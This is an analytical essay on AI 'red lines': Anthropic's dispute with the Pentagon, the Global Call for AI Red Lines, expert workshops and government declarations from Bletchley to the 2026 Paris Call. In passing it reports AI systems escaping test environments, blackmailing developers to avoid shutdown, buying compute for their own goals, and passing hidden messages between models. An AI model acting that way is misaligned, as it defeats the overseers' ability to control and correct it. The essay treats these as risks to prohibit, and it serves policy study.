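Anthropic would probably not have known if the Department had breached the military limits, so it did not keep them because a breach would have been obvious. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or see how the Department was using Claude. But everyone could see whether Anthropic gave in. The Department had set a deadline and demanded specific wording, so if Anthropic had signed, reporters would have known by that evening that it had abandoned its red lines. The pause pledge, by contrast, depended on whether safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone else's agreement.

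**Dealing with a single customer** also made the refusal simpler, since Anthropic had to say no to only one department, while a useful pause in AI development requires several competitors to stop. This only partly explains why Anthropic held firm, because rivals could undo the military refusal too. If another company supplies an unrestricted model, the surveillance goes ahead without Claude. When Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, it treated its competitors' behaviour as a reason to keep going, but it did not treat their willingness to serve the Pentagon as a reason to give in. Amodei's argument about surveillance was partly about what Anthropic should be willing to help with, and Anthropic could refuse to help even if it could not stop the surveillance.

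Public sympathy probably did not cause the refusal, since most of the visible support came after Amodei had announced it. That support may have made backing down more embarrassing. At first, though, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it.

The cost looked very large at the time. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The damage was bearable, partly because Lin blocked the measures in March. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A long pause in development might have threatened the whole business. Anthropic may have judged that it could survive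 losing the government as a customer but not falling behind its rivals. That would not make the refusal less brave, but it suggests that companies will find red lines easiest to keep when they do not apply to their main product.

Anthropic's opponents used its warnings about catastrophic risk against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

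Anthropic also kept acting on those dangers after it weakened the pledge. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported on 30 November that the company had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer. But Anthropic can end this voluntary delay whenever it is satisfied, whereas dropping either military limit would require it to sign a contract that the Department would be eager to announce.

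## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, at a meeting in New York to mark the United Nations' 80th anniversary. More than 200 prominent people had signed the appeal, but they had not agreed on any specific red lines. Five months later, Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's narrower limits, which covered two uses of AI.

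The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised the campaign. Global Call for AI Red Lines' launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers among the signatories, along with 70 organisations. By July 2026, the campaign claimed more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations on its website. The presidents and prime ministers among them had all left office.

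### A call for lines that others will draw

The text is less than 200 words long. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but don't name any red lines themselves. The organisers give examples elsewhere on the website, but add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines".

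They think the definitions should come out of talks between scientists and diplomats. They also want specialists to work on the lines in their own fields, and mention that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had begun listing ways people might misuse AI. In the proposal from the campaign's companion article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, policymakers, regulators and experts would draw the boundaries, and developers would then have to prove that their systems stay inside them.

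This is a reasonable division of labour. A few non-profits have no authority to decide how much help with a virus is too much, and governments are more likely to keep to a line they helped to write. But it also lets people who want incompatible things sign the same call. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was on the list of signatories in July 2026. One of the organisers' examples is a ban on developing AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, which might cross that line, depending on what counts as authorisation. Pachocki could sign without settling that question, and so could someone who wants OpenAI to abandon the project.

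The deadline is the most specific part of the call, but the organisers soften it on their website. The call asks for an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. The website suggests that by then the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce talks on a treaty. Either step would only start a negotiation. Five weeks before the deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

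### The ten examples

In July 2026, the website gave ten examples of possible red lines. Six would prohibit uses of AI:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- making users believe that they are dealing with a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts

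The other four concern the systems themselves. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

Five of the ten red lines deal directly with catastrophic risk: the one on nuclear launch and the four on the AI systems themselves. Autonomous weapons and mass persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe, but they could also do serious harm well short of one.

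The examples also differ in strictness. The two on self-replication and shutdown would stop a developer from building certain systems. The one on weapons of mass destruction applies only to deployment, so a company could build a model it covers and keep it in the laboratory. The cyber example prohibits only "uncontrolled" release, much like a rule that requires safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it complied when it sold GPT-6 Astra with filters and limited the most dangerous features to a small group.

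The organisers credit the line on self-replication to Chinese and American scientists, but they dropped one of its conditions, a change readers would notice only by comparing the two texts. The scientists in Beijing had required both human approval and assistance, while the campaign asks only for authorisation. A model that trained its successor on a manager's orders but without human assistance would arguably cross the Beijing line but not the campaign's. The campaign's ten lines also include no counterpart to the Beijing lines on power seeking and deception.

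### Two additions

Children's safety and large-scale persuasion are the two newer examples. Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, a summary of coverage of the launch, lists most of the other eight but neither of these. Adding them reduced the share of catastrophic items from five in eight to five in ten, though the organisers removed none of those items. The cyber example also appears to have become more detailed, and it now covers AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

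Both additions reflected existing concerns. The call itself had always mentioned the manipulation of "individuals including children", and the companion article had already used child sexual abuse material as an example of a forbidden use. Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025), published two and a half weeks after the launch, used the same example. Including that example in the main list mostly made the list consistent with what the campaign had said elsewhere.

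Besides a prohibition, the children's example includes a call for child-rights impact assessments before AI systems meant for children are released, and for continuous monitoring afterwards. These may be good rules, but they are conditions for selling a product, so a list of things AI must never do now includes some ordinary product regulation.

The examples in some news reports were mostly things people might do with AI. Malay Mail (2025) listed nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonation. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* mentioned nuclear launch and mass surveillance. These are easier to explain in a sentence than a model that copies itself, but a reader who saw only these examples might not have realised that the campaign was also about losing control of AI.

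### What 76 experts in London would forbid

The Future Society sought expert opinion on red lines at its Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks should never be permitted and how red lines could prevent them. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included people from leading AI developers and national AI safety institutes.

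The Future Society sorted their answers into seven domains:

1. large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
2. loss of control
3. CBRN threats
4. offensive cyber capabilities
5. autonomous control of critical infrastructure
6. lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
7. human rights and justice

Its write-up lists eighteen proposed lines, some of which overlap. Ten concern loss of control, cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, critical infrastructure or nuclear launch. Human rights and justice has four, the most of any domain, while CBRN weapons has only one. The four include a ban on letting AI decide criminal sentences and a right to challenge any AI decision that materially affects a person's life.

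There may be only one CBRN line because several participants preferred to rely on the existing treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to have courts apply them to AI. They feared that new negotiations would produce something weaker. A domain may need few new lines because states already forbid so much in it. Counting lines roughly shows how broad a discussion was, but it doesn't measure how much people cared about each subject.

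Some of the proposals on loss of control were practical. One would keep advanced models away from large financial or cloud computing services, so that a model pursuing its own goals could not buy more computing power. Banks and cloud providers could help enforce this without inspecting the model's goals, which nobody can do directly. But participants pointed out that a capable model might persuade a person to make the purchase for it. Another proposal, which came up under three separate domains, was to ban hidden messages between models.

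On children's safety, participants proposed bans on AI that encourages self-harm and on publicly available systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. They disagreed about how far to restrict children's use of AI more generally. Some wanted strict bans, while others warned that broad ones could violate children's freedom of expression or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. Almost everyone can support a red line against abuse images, but putting children's safety as a whole on the agenda also means long debates about tutoring, privacy and screen time.

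The participants were also less hopeful about treaties than the campaign that had helped bring them together, which ten weeks earlier had asked for an international agreement with robust enforcement within fifteen months. They expected governments competing over AI to avoid binding international limits. They broadly agreed that working through existing coalitions and laws was more practical, for instance by writing red lines into procurement rules or drafting model laws that countries could adapt.

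### Convergence or dilution?

The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries in six months, including the one in London, and that the same six domains "surfaced independently" every time. These were loss of control, help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, the manipulation of large populations, and the safety of children. The London experts produced eight domains, if manipulation and children's safety count separately, as they do in an annex to the London write-up. The eight are those six plus critical infrastructure and human rights.

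The workshops were not fully independent of the campaign. The Future Society co-launched the campaign, organised the London session and analysed the discussion, and its write-up describes the session as building on the call. The participants had probably seen the campaign's examples before they were asked for their own. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are also likely to favour them. Still, the workshops drew officials from countries as different as Brazil, India, Japan and Denmark, and it is useful to know that these groups found none of the six domains absurd.

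The red-line format seems to have kept some subjects out. The opening paragraph of the call names mass unemployment and widespread disinformation alongside engineered pandemics. But unemployment is not among the ten examples, the six domains or the eight from London, probably because nobody knows what a ban on it would forbid. Thousands of companies might each replace a few workers without any single system or decision crossing a line. Disinformation was easier to turn into a prohibition, and it is included in the example on mass persuasion.

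But whether a subject suits a ban has little to do with how catastrophic it is. A red line against child abuse images is much easier to write than one against loss of control. Red lines therefore keep concerns like jobs, which call for policies, from displacing catastrophic risk on the agenda, but concerns like child abuse and impersonation, which call for bans, can still displace it.

The organisers would probably reply that this isn't dilution, because everything on the list is universally unacceptable. They describe red lines as the least that states can agree on, and almost every state would agree that AI must not generate images of child abuse. Adding that line does not weaken the line on weapons, whereas adding a topic to a summit programme leaves less time for the others.

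This is partly right, but diplomats still have to negotiate each item, and they will finish the easy ones first. Suppose a group of governments agrees to ban abuse images, social scoring and chatbots that pretend to be human. The group could announce that it had adopted international red lines for AI. Those bans would do some good, but they would leave out all five catastrophic examples. The campaign would find it awkward to object because it never endorsed a particular line.

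Some items on the list are also not universally considered unacceptable. In November 2026, Guterres was still urging states to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which he would not have needed to do if they all found such weapons intolerable. Universal disapproval is a poor guide to danger because people can agree completely about a limited harm while disagreeing about a catastrophic one, particularly if the catastrophe has never happened.

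The wider list could also help keep catastrophic risks on the agenda. The press release described deaths and delusions linked to AI as "early glimpses of far greater dangers". A minister who would not attend a meeting on self-replicating software might attend one on children and hear about both subjects there. Nobody has published a record of how the workshops divided their time, so it is hard to tell whether the newer subjects drew attention to the older ones or away from them.

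### What other appeals asked for

The organisers considered using the word "extinction" in the call but left it out, mainly because they believed that most heads of state and many organisations would otherwise have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they thought policymakers would find more concrete.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released a shorter and stricter statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes a preamble that mentions "potential human extinction".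 Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, had signed the Global Call and also signed this statement. The mention of extinction did not deter her, though her choice does not show what others would have done.

Other appeals followed in 2026. In July, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate halt to frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) prints their statement. The table also includes the employees' letter in support of Anthropic.

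| Appeal | What the signatories want | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines, which others will define | Over 200 prominent people at launch, including former heads of state and senior staff at AI companies |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Over 800 people at launch, including scientists, royalty and conservative commentators |
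| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refusal by Google and OpenAI to supply models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees by 10 March |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government help to prepare for a possible slowdown | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives |
| Civil society moratorium call, September 2026 | An immediate halt to developing and selling frontier AI until governments and companies meet five conditions | Over 60 organisations and experts, many of whom work on rights and social justice |

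### Who was willing to sign

The totals in the table are not comparable, so they do not show whether a specific demand reduces support. The superintelligence statement began with four times as many names as the Global Call, but the Global Call accepts only people and organisations of "significant standing or achievement", and its team reviews every submission. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) also counts public figures among the 800, and the statement's organisers had sought supporters beyond the usual scientists.

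Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both conservative commentators, signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to Castanet, the institute was trying to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. A clear demand may have helped, because people who distrust the UN could oppose superintelligence without supporting a treaty process. But good recruiting would also explain much of the difference in support between the statement and the Global Call.

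Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the actor Stephen Fry signed both the Global Call and the superintelligence statement, so the Call's open wording was not needed to win their support. Russell said the superintelligence statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description makes the statement sound closer to the Seoul commitments than to an absolute line, but unlike those commitments, it does not let a developer lift the prohibition by deciding that its own safeguards are good enough.

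Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Global Call but that their chief executives had not. People Matters reported that Elon Musk and other AI executives had not signed the superintelligence statement either. If the Global Call's red lines were left undefined partly to attract these executives, that did not persuade them to sign.

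Some employees of AI companies did sign the call, including Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation. It had joined the Seoul commitments without publishing a safety framework, and a company in that position can easily support another general appeal.

The moratorium call is much more demanding, and it also covers a wide range of concerns. Its signatories want governments to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to contain it, a demand that directly addresses catastrophic risk. They also want environmental and human rights checks, and criminal liability for executives. The harms they list include fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. An appeal can therefore be strict about what must stop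 while giving many different reasons for it. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, signed both this call and the open-ended one, according to its *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*.

People who build AI seem more willing to sign a statement that would not restrict their own work, and this may matter more than how many things the statement forbids. The statement signed by the most employees forbids nothing. The employees' letter was specific, but an engineer could refuse to help with autonomous killing and keep developing the same model for everyone else. A ban on superintelligence would end the project that some AI employees were hired to work on.

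Serving politicians were also cautious. The 22 leaders who backed an appeal for testing and oversight in September 2026 did not specify any thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

### Critics on both sides

People who wanted more from the Global Call complained that it was vague. Transformer noted that the signatories had not said what the red lines should be. It called the statement a meaningful step towards international consensus, but said it was unlikely to change much in practice, mainly because of American opposition. Some people who worry about human extinction were disappointed that the call never mentioned it and that its examples left out superintelligence. A defender could answer that a ban on self-improvement would stop a system before it became superintelligent, but someone would have to define self-improvement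 well enough to enforce the ban.

Many of the experts in London had a related worry, that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical ways to verify them. The campaign asks for verification and suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But inspectors need to know what to look for. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges because a treaty and its technical annexes specify which ones matter, whereas the call leaves the equivalent details for later.

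Other critics fear that red lines would go too far. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the campaign's lead organisers, asked at a meeting during the launch week whether red lines would "stop innovation", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also spoke for the organisers of the superintelligence statement, answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and compared AI with nuclear technology. Fast Company described the campaign's lines as narrow prohibitions on the most severe risks rather than a general moratorium.

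The companion article gives companies more reason to worry than that description suggests. Its contributors ask whether developers can prove that today's language models will stay within behavioural red lines, and answer that "probably they cannot". A developer that could not prove this would have to redesign its system, whatever the expense. For example, a rule might forbid chatbots from ever claiming to be human, even when a user tries to trick them into it. A company might test a million conversations and find no violation, but the next user could still invent a trick that works. If regulators demanded strong proof of compliance before release, even this modest-sounding rule could keep most current chatbots off the market.

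The call can seem both too vague and too strict, partly because it sets no standard for how much proof a developer would need. A sceptical campaigner can imagine a symbolic treaty, while a company lawyer can imagine a test no developer could pass. More precise lines would address some of both complaints and force the signatories to find out whether they agree.

The US government objected to this kind of effort even before the launch. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that too many international initiatives had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. A year later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked states to agree on red lines. The United States was meanwhile promoting the "Carolina Principles". According to cash.ch's *KI könnte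 gemäss Vereinten Nationen Existenz der Menschheit gefährden*, these would have governments avoid new AI laws and write rules only for novel uses.

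## What governments signed, from Bletchley in 2023 to the United Nations in 2026

Governments have signed several texts on AI since 2023, and nearly all of them describe risks without forbidding anything. Unlike the red lines drawn by scientists, campaigners and companies, these texts show what happens to catastrophic risk on the policy agenda without a prohibition to keep it there. Catastrophic risk faded from the agenda between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the Delhi summit of February 2026, then returned within months.

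### Four summits

The word "catastrophic" appears only once in the Bletchley Declaration, but six of the ten paragraphs in the text published by the UK government mention frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The governments also agreed on an agenda of identifying the frontier AI risks they shared and building policies to deal with them.

Six months later, in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints it with a longer statement that ministers signed the next day. Only one of the leaders' nine paragraphs mentions frontier AI. The ministers devoted six of their thirteen main paragraphs to safety and the rest to subjects such as copyright, small businesses, energy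 use, retraining and cultural diversity.

Neither Seoul text contains the word "catastrophic", but the ministers used "severe" eight times and were more exact about the dangers than the Bletchley Declaration. They named AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for instance through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". That wording is very close to the line on self-copying that the scientists in Beijing had written two months earlier. The ministers may have borrowed it, or both groups may have used a phrase already common among specialists. But the scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to do this, while the ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a system that can.

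The third summit, which France called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement set six priorities, including access to AI, the future of work, market concentration and the environment. Safety appeared in one of them, in a list of adjectives that began with "open" and "inclusive". About sixty countries signed, including China and India. The United States and the UK refused, and the UK objected that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

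*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how little room the organisers gave to safety. Speakers on new security threats and companies' safety frameworks had to present in hotels around the city, and the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

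A year after the Paris summit, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the UK, endorsed the closing declaration. It covers access to computing power, skills, science, economic growth and social inclusion, and treats safety mainly as a way to build trust in AI. Neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration mentions catastrophic risk.

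The last two rows of the table are appeals that governments launched in the autumn of 2026.

| Text | On catastrophic risk | Other subjects | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Bias, privacy, public services, development | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Severe" risks from weapons and loss of oversight, with a promise to identify thresholds | Innovation, copyright, energy use, education | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
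| Paris summit, February 2025 | Nothing | Access, jobs, market concentration, environment | About 60 countries, including China but not the US |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Nothing | Access, skills, science, growth | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Models that evade safeguards and break into real systems, with thresholds left undefined | Fair access to expertise | 22 leaders at launch, but not those of the US or China |
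| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluations for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control | Wider adoption of AI, legal certainty | Six countries and ten companies at launch, but not the US or China |

The summit texts fit the argument about dilution fairly well. As more countries and subjects were added, catastrophic risk got less space, and nobody had to argue against it. At the Paris summit, though, discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too, according to RUSI, and the case for building and using AI quickly gained most. That doesn't fit the usual explanation, that bias, jobs and child safety crowd out catastrophic risk. A red line might help keep catastrophic risk on the agenda alongside other dangers, but it's harder to see how it would help when the host would rather discuss investment.

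Only two of the six texts in the table were signed by both the US and China. The first was Bletchley, when AI summits were new and the text committed nobody to very much. The second was Delhi, which committed them to even less. But the two countries had already agreed on something quite specific about nuclear weapons, so they can agree on more than generalities.

### The promise to draw lines

At the Seoul summit, governments came close to promising red lines of their own. Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

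The promise sounded firmer with each retelling. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* described thresholds at which the risks would be "unacceptable" without safeguards. The ministers had only called the risks severe, which describes the danger without committing anyone to refuse it.

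The ministers had also not said what would happen when a model reached a threshold. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". If the ministers had kept their promise and agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, a government whose leading developer built such a model would have known that the risk was severe. But allowing the release, even without safeguards, would not have breached anything the government had signed.

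The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* tried to hold the Seoul signatories to the plan. It urged them to use the Paris summit to start work on compatible national frameworks, "beginning with risk thresholds for advanced AI systems". It noted that Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, had said she wanted concrete actions instead of more voluntary commitments. Agreed thresholds would have been one such action, but the Paris statement contained none and only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

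The Delhi declaration did not revive the idea of governments agreeing on thresholds. Leading AI companies made new promises there too, but these were to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. People who still wanted agreed thresholds were mostly meeting elsewhere. At the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, for example, The Future Society held closed sessions on "viable diplomatic pathways" to measurable, enforceable red lines.

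In November 2026, France hosted another meeting on AI safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the earlier work its signatories were building on, including the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul. It leaves out the promise that ministers made there a day later.

The companies' promise was probably easier to remember because it produced frameworks that researchers could count. The ministers made their promise jointly, so no particular minister had failed to deliver when the date passed.

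A promise to set a red line therefore protects an agenda much less than an actual red line might. The ministers had not set a prohibition, so the French hosts had none to weaken or delete, and reporters could not ask why one had disappeared. The Centre for Future Generations could still quote the promise, but that was not enough to protect the agenda.

Politics may explain the failure better than the wording does. The two hosts and the most important signatory had all changed leaders or entered a political crisis by the time the proposals were due. Donelan's party lost power in the UK six weeks after the summit, South Korea's parliament impeached its president in December 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A government with that attitude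 might have abandoned a finished red line just as readily, although it would have had to do so openly.

### A line that two presidents could agree on

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is in effect a use prohibition, because it means neither country may let an AI system decide on a nuclear strike. According to the White House, the presidents also stressed that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a piece of general risk language that few people remember.

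The commitment was possible because it was narrow. Neither president wanted to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, and each had reason to fear that the other side's machine might make a mistake. The US, the UK and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so Biden gave up nothing new. China had been slower to say so publicly, but it didn't have to reveal how many warheads it has or admit inspectors. It is also much faster for two governments to agree on a sentence than for 28.

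The red line also doesn't cover most of what militaries want AI for. An AI system could still watch for missile launches, assess whether an attack is real, and recommend a target. If it reported incoming missiles with 97 per cent confidence and suggested one option, and the president had six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, as the line requires, but would need a lot of nerve to overrule the system. This is another case of the specification problem, because it is much harder to define how much of the thinking a person must do than to state who must decide.

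Nobody outside the two governments can verify the commitment. Both may keep it anyway, since each would want to even if the other didn't, so its success would be weak evidence that governments will keep red lines that require them to give something up. A ban on models that can discover new software flaws, for example, would deprive both countries' companies of a valuable product and their spies of a valuable tool.

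It is unclear whether the commitment is still joint policy. Biden left office two months after the meeting, and Trump has not clearly renewed it with Xi. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* links to a report that the US and China are setting up an AI hotline. A hotline could help in a crisis by letting the governments talk about an accident, but it doesn't commit them to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The nuclear red line also hasn't led to others between the two countries, though its supporters might have hoped it would.

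### Geneva: what governments wanted most

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. According to the dilution argument, wider membership of this kind will change an agenda.

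*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries build, test and use AI themselves. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, ranked safety first.

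The programme reflected both wishes. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others were opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, and human rights with human oversight. In his opening speech, Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on children's safety, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all data centres by 2030. All four proposals are reasonable, but only the controls on autonomous weapons have much to do with catastrophic risk.

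Some capacity-building is safety work, so it would be unfair to dismiss it all as a distraction. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, on how unevenly the world has prepared. High-income countries have 500 teams to respond to cyber incidents, and low-income countries have six. A country without people who can test a model would have to take the developer's word on whether it has crossed a red line. But capacity-building also covers language data, teacher training and cheaper computing power, so a government can put it first without thinking about catastrophe at all.

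Two of the best-known supporters of red lines chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advised the Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio signed the Beijing red lines, and Maria Ressa launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The panel's first report, which they presented to every government in the world, covered seven areas and warned that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were falling behind what the agents could do. Bengio and Ressa deliberately proposed no red lines or other policies in it because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

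Rival groups of countries also supported other AI initiatives that summer. In June, the US and 34 other countries backed a joint statement on AI opportunity. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. Neither initiative focuses on prohibitions, and each attracted about as many countries as any appeal to control frontier AI did that year.

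### September: red lines from one official, thresholds from 22 leaders

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He asked the countries that develop AI or supply its parts to agree on what it must never do. His clearest example, quoted by Stanciuc, was AI that "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being turned off, which he called "too powerful".

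The human rights official's example of AI that is too powerful concerned loss of control, which is surprising because his office might be expected to emphasize surveillance or discrimination. He did also complain that "a handful of men" hold almost unlimited power over AI. His standard is easier to check than most of the Beijing lines, since a model in a sealed test either gets out or doesn't. But several models had already gotten out, so if governments had adopted his standard that day, they would have had to decide what to do about systems already in use.

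Two weeks later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore were among the 22 who endorsed it. According to Hindustan Times, they want developers to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

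The leaders also asked UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross "defined capability thresholds". They didn't define the thresholds and were starting from scratch, even though the Seoul ministers had promised to work on them more than two years earlier. A meeting is also a much weaker response than a ban or even a requirement for safeguards. If a company announced that its new model could design a pathogen, for example, the institution would call a meeting. That could still be useful, because nobody currently has the job of calling one.

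By 20 November, 32 states (about one in six UN members) and the European Commission had signed. The UK, France, the US and China were not among the signatories at the launch, so most of the leading developers were based in countries that had not endorsed it.

### November: Paris again, then Barbados

France issued its own appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The first six countries to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the US did not sign.

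The agreement differs markedly from the outcome of the Paris summit of February 2025. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and alert each other to serious incidents. Developers promised to set up ways of shutting their models down, and governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

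These dangers are close to those that ministers at Seoul and scientists in Beijing had listed, but the signatories set no shared limit on risk. CeSIA, the French group that helped to organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the declaration was too weak. A company could evaluate its model, publish an alarming result, confirm that the off switch works, and release the model without breaching the Paris Call. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, later suggested making agreement to the call's principles a condition for access to markets. That would give companies a strong reason to sign, but it would not set limits on what they may build.

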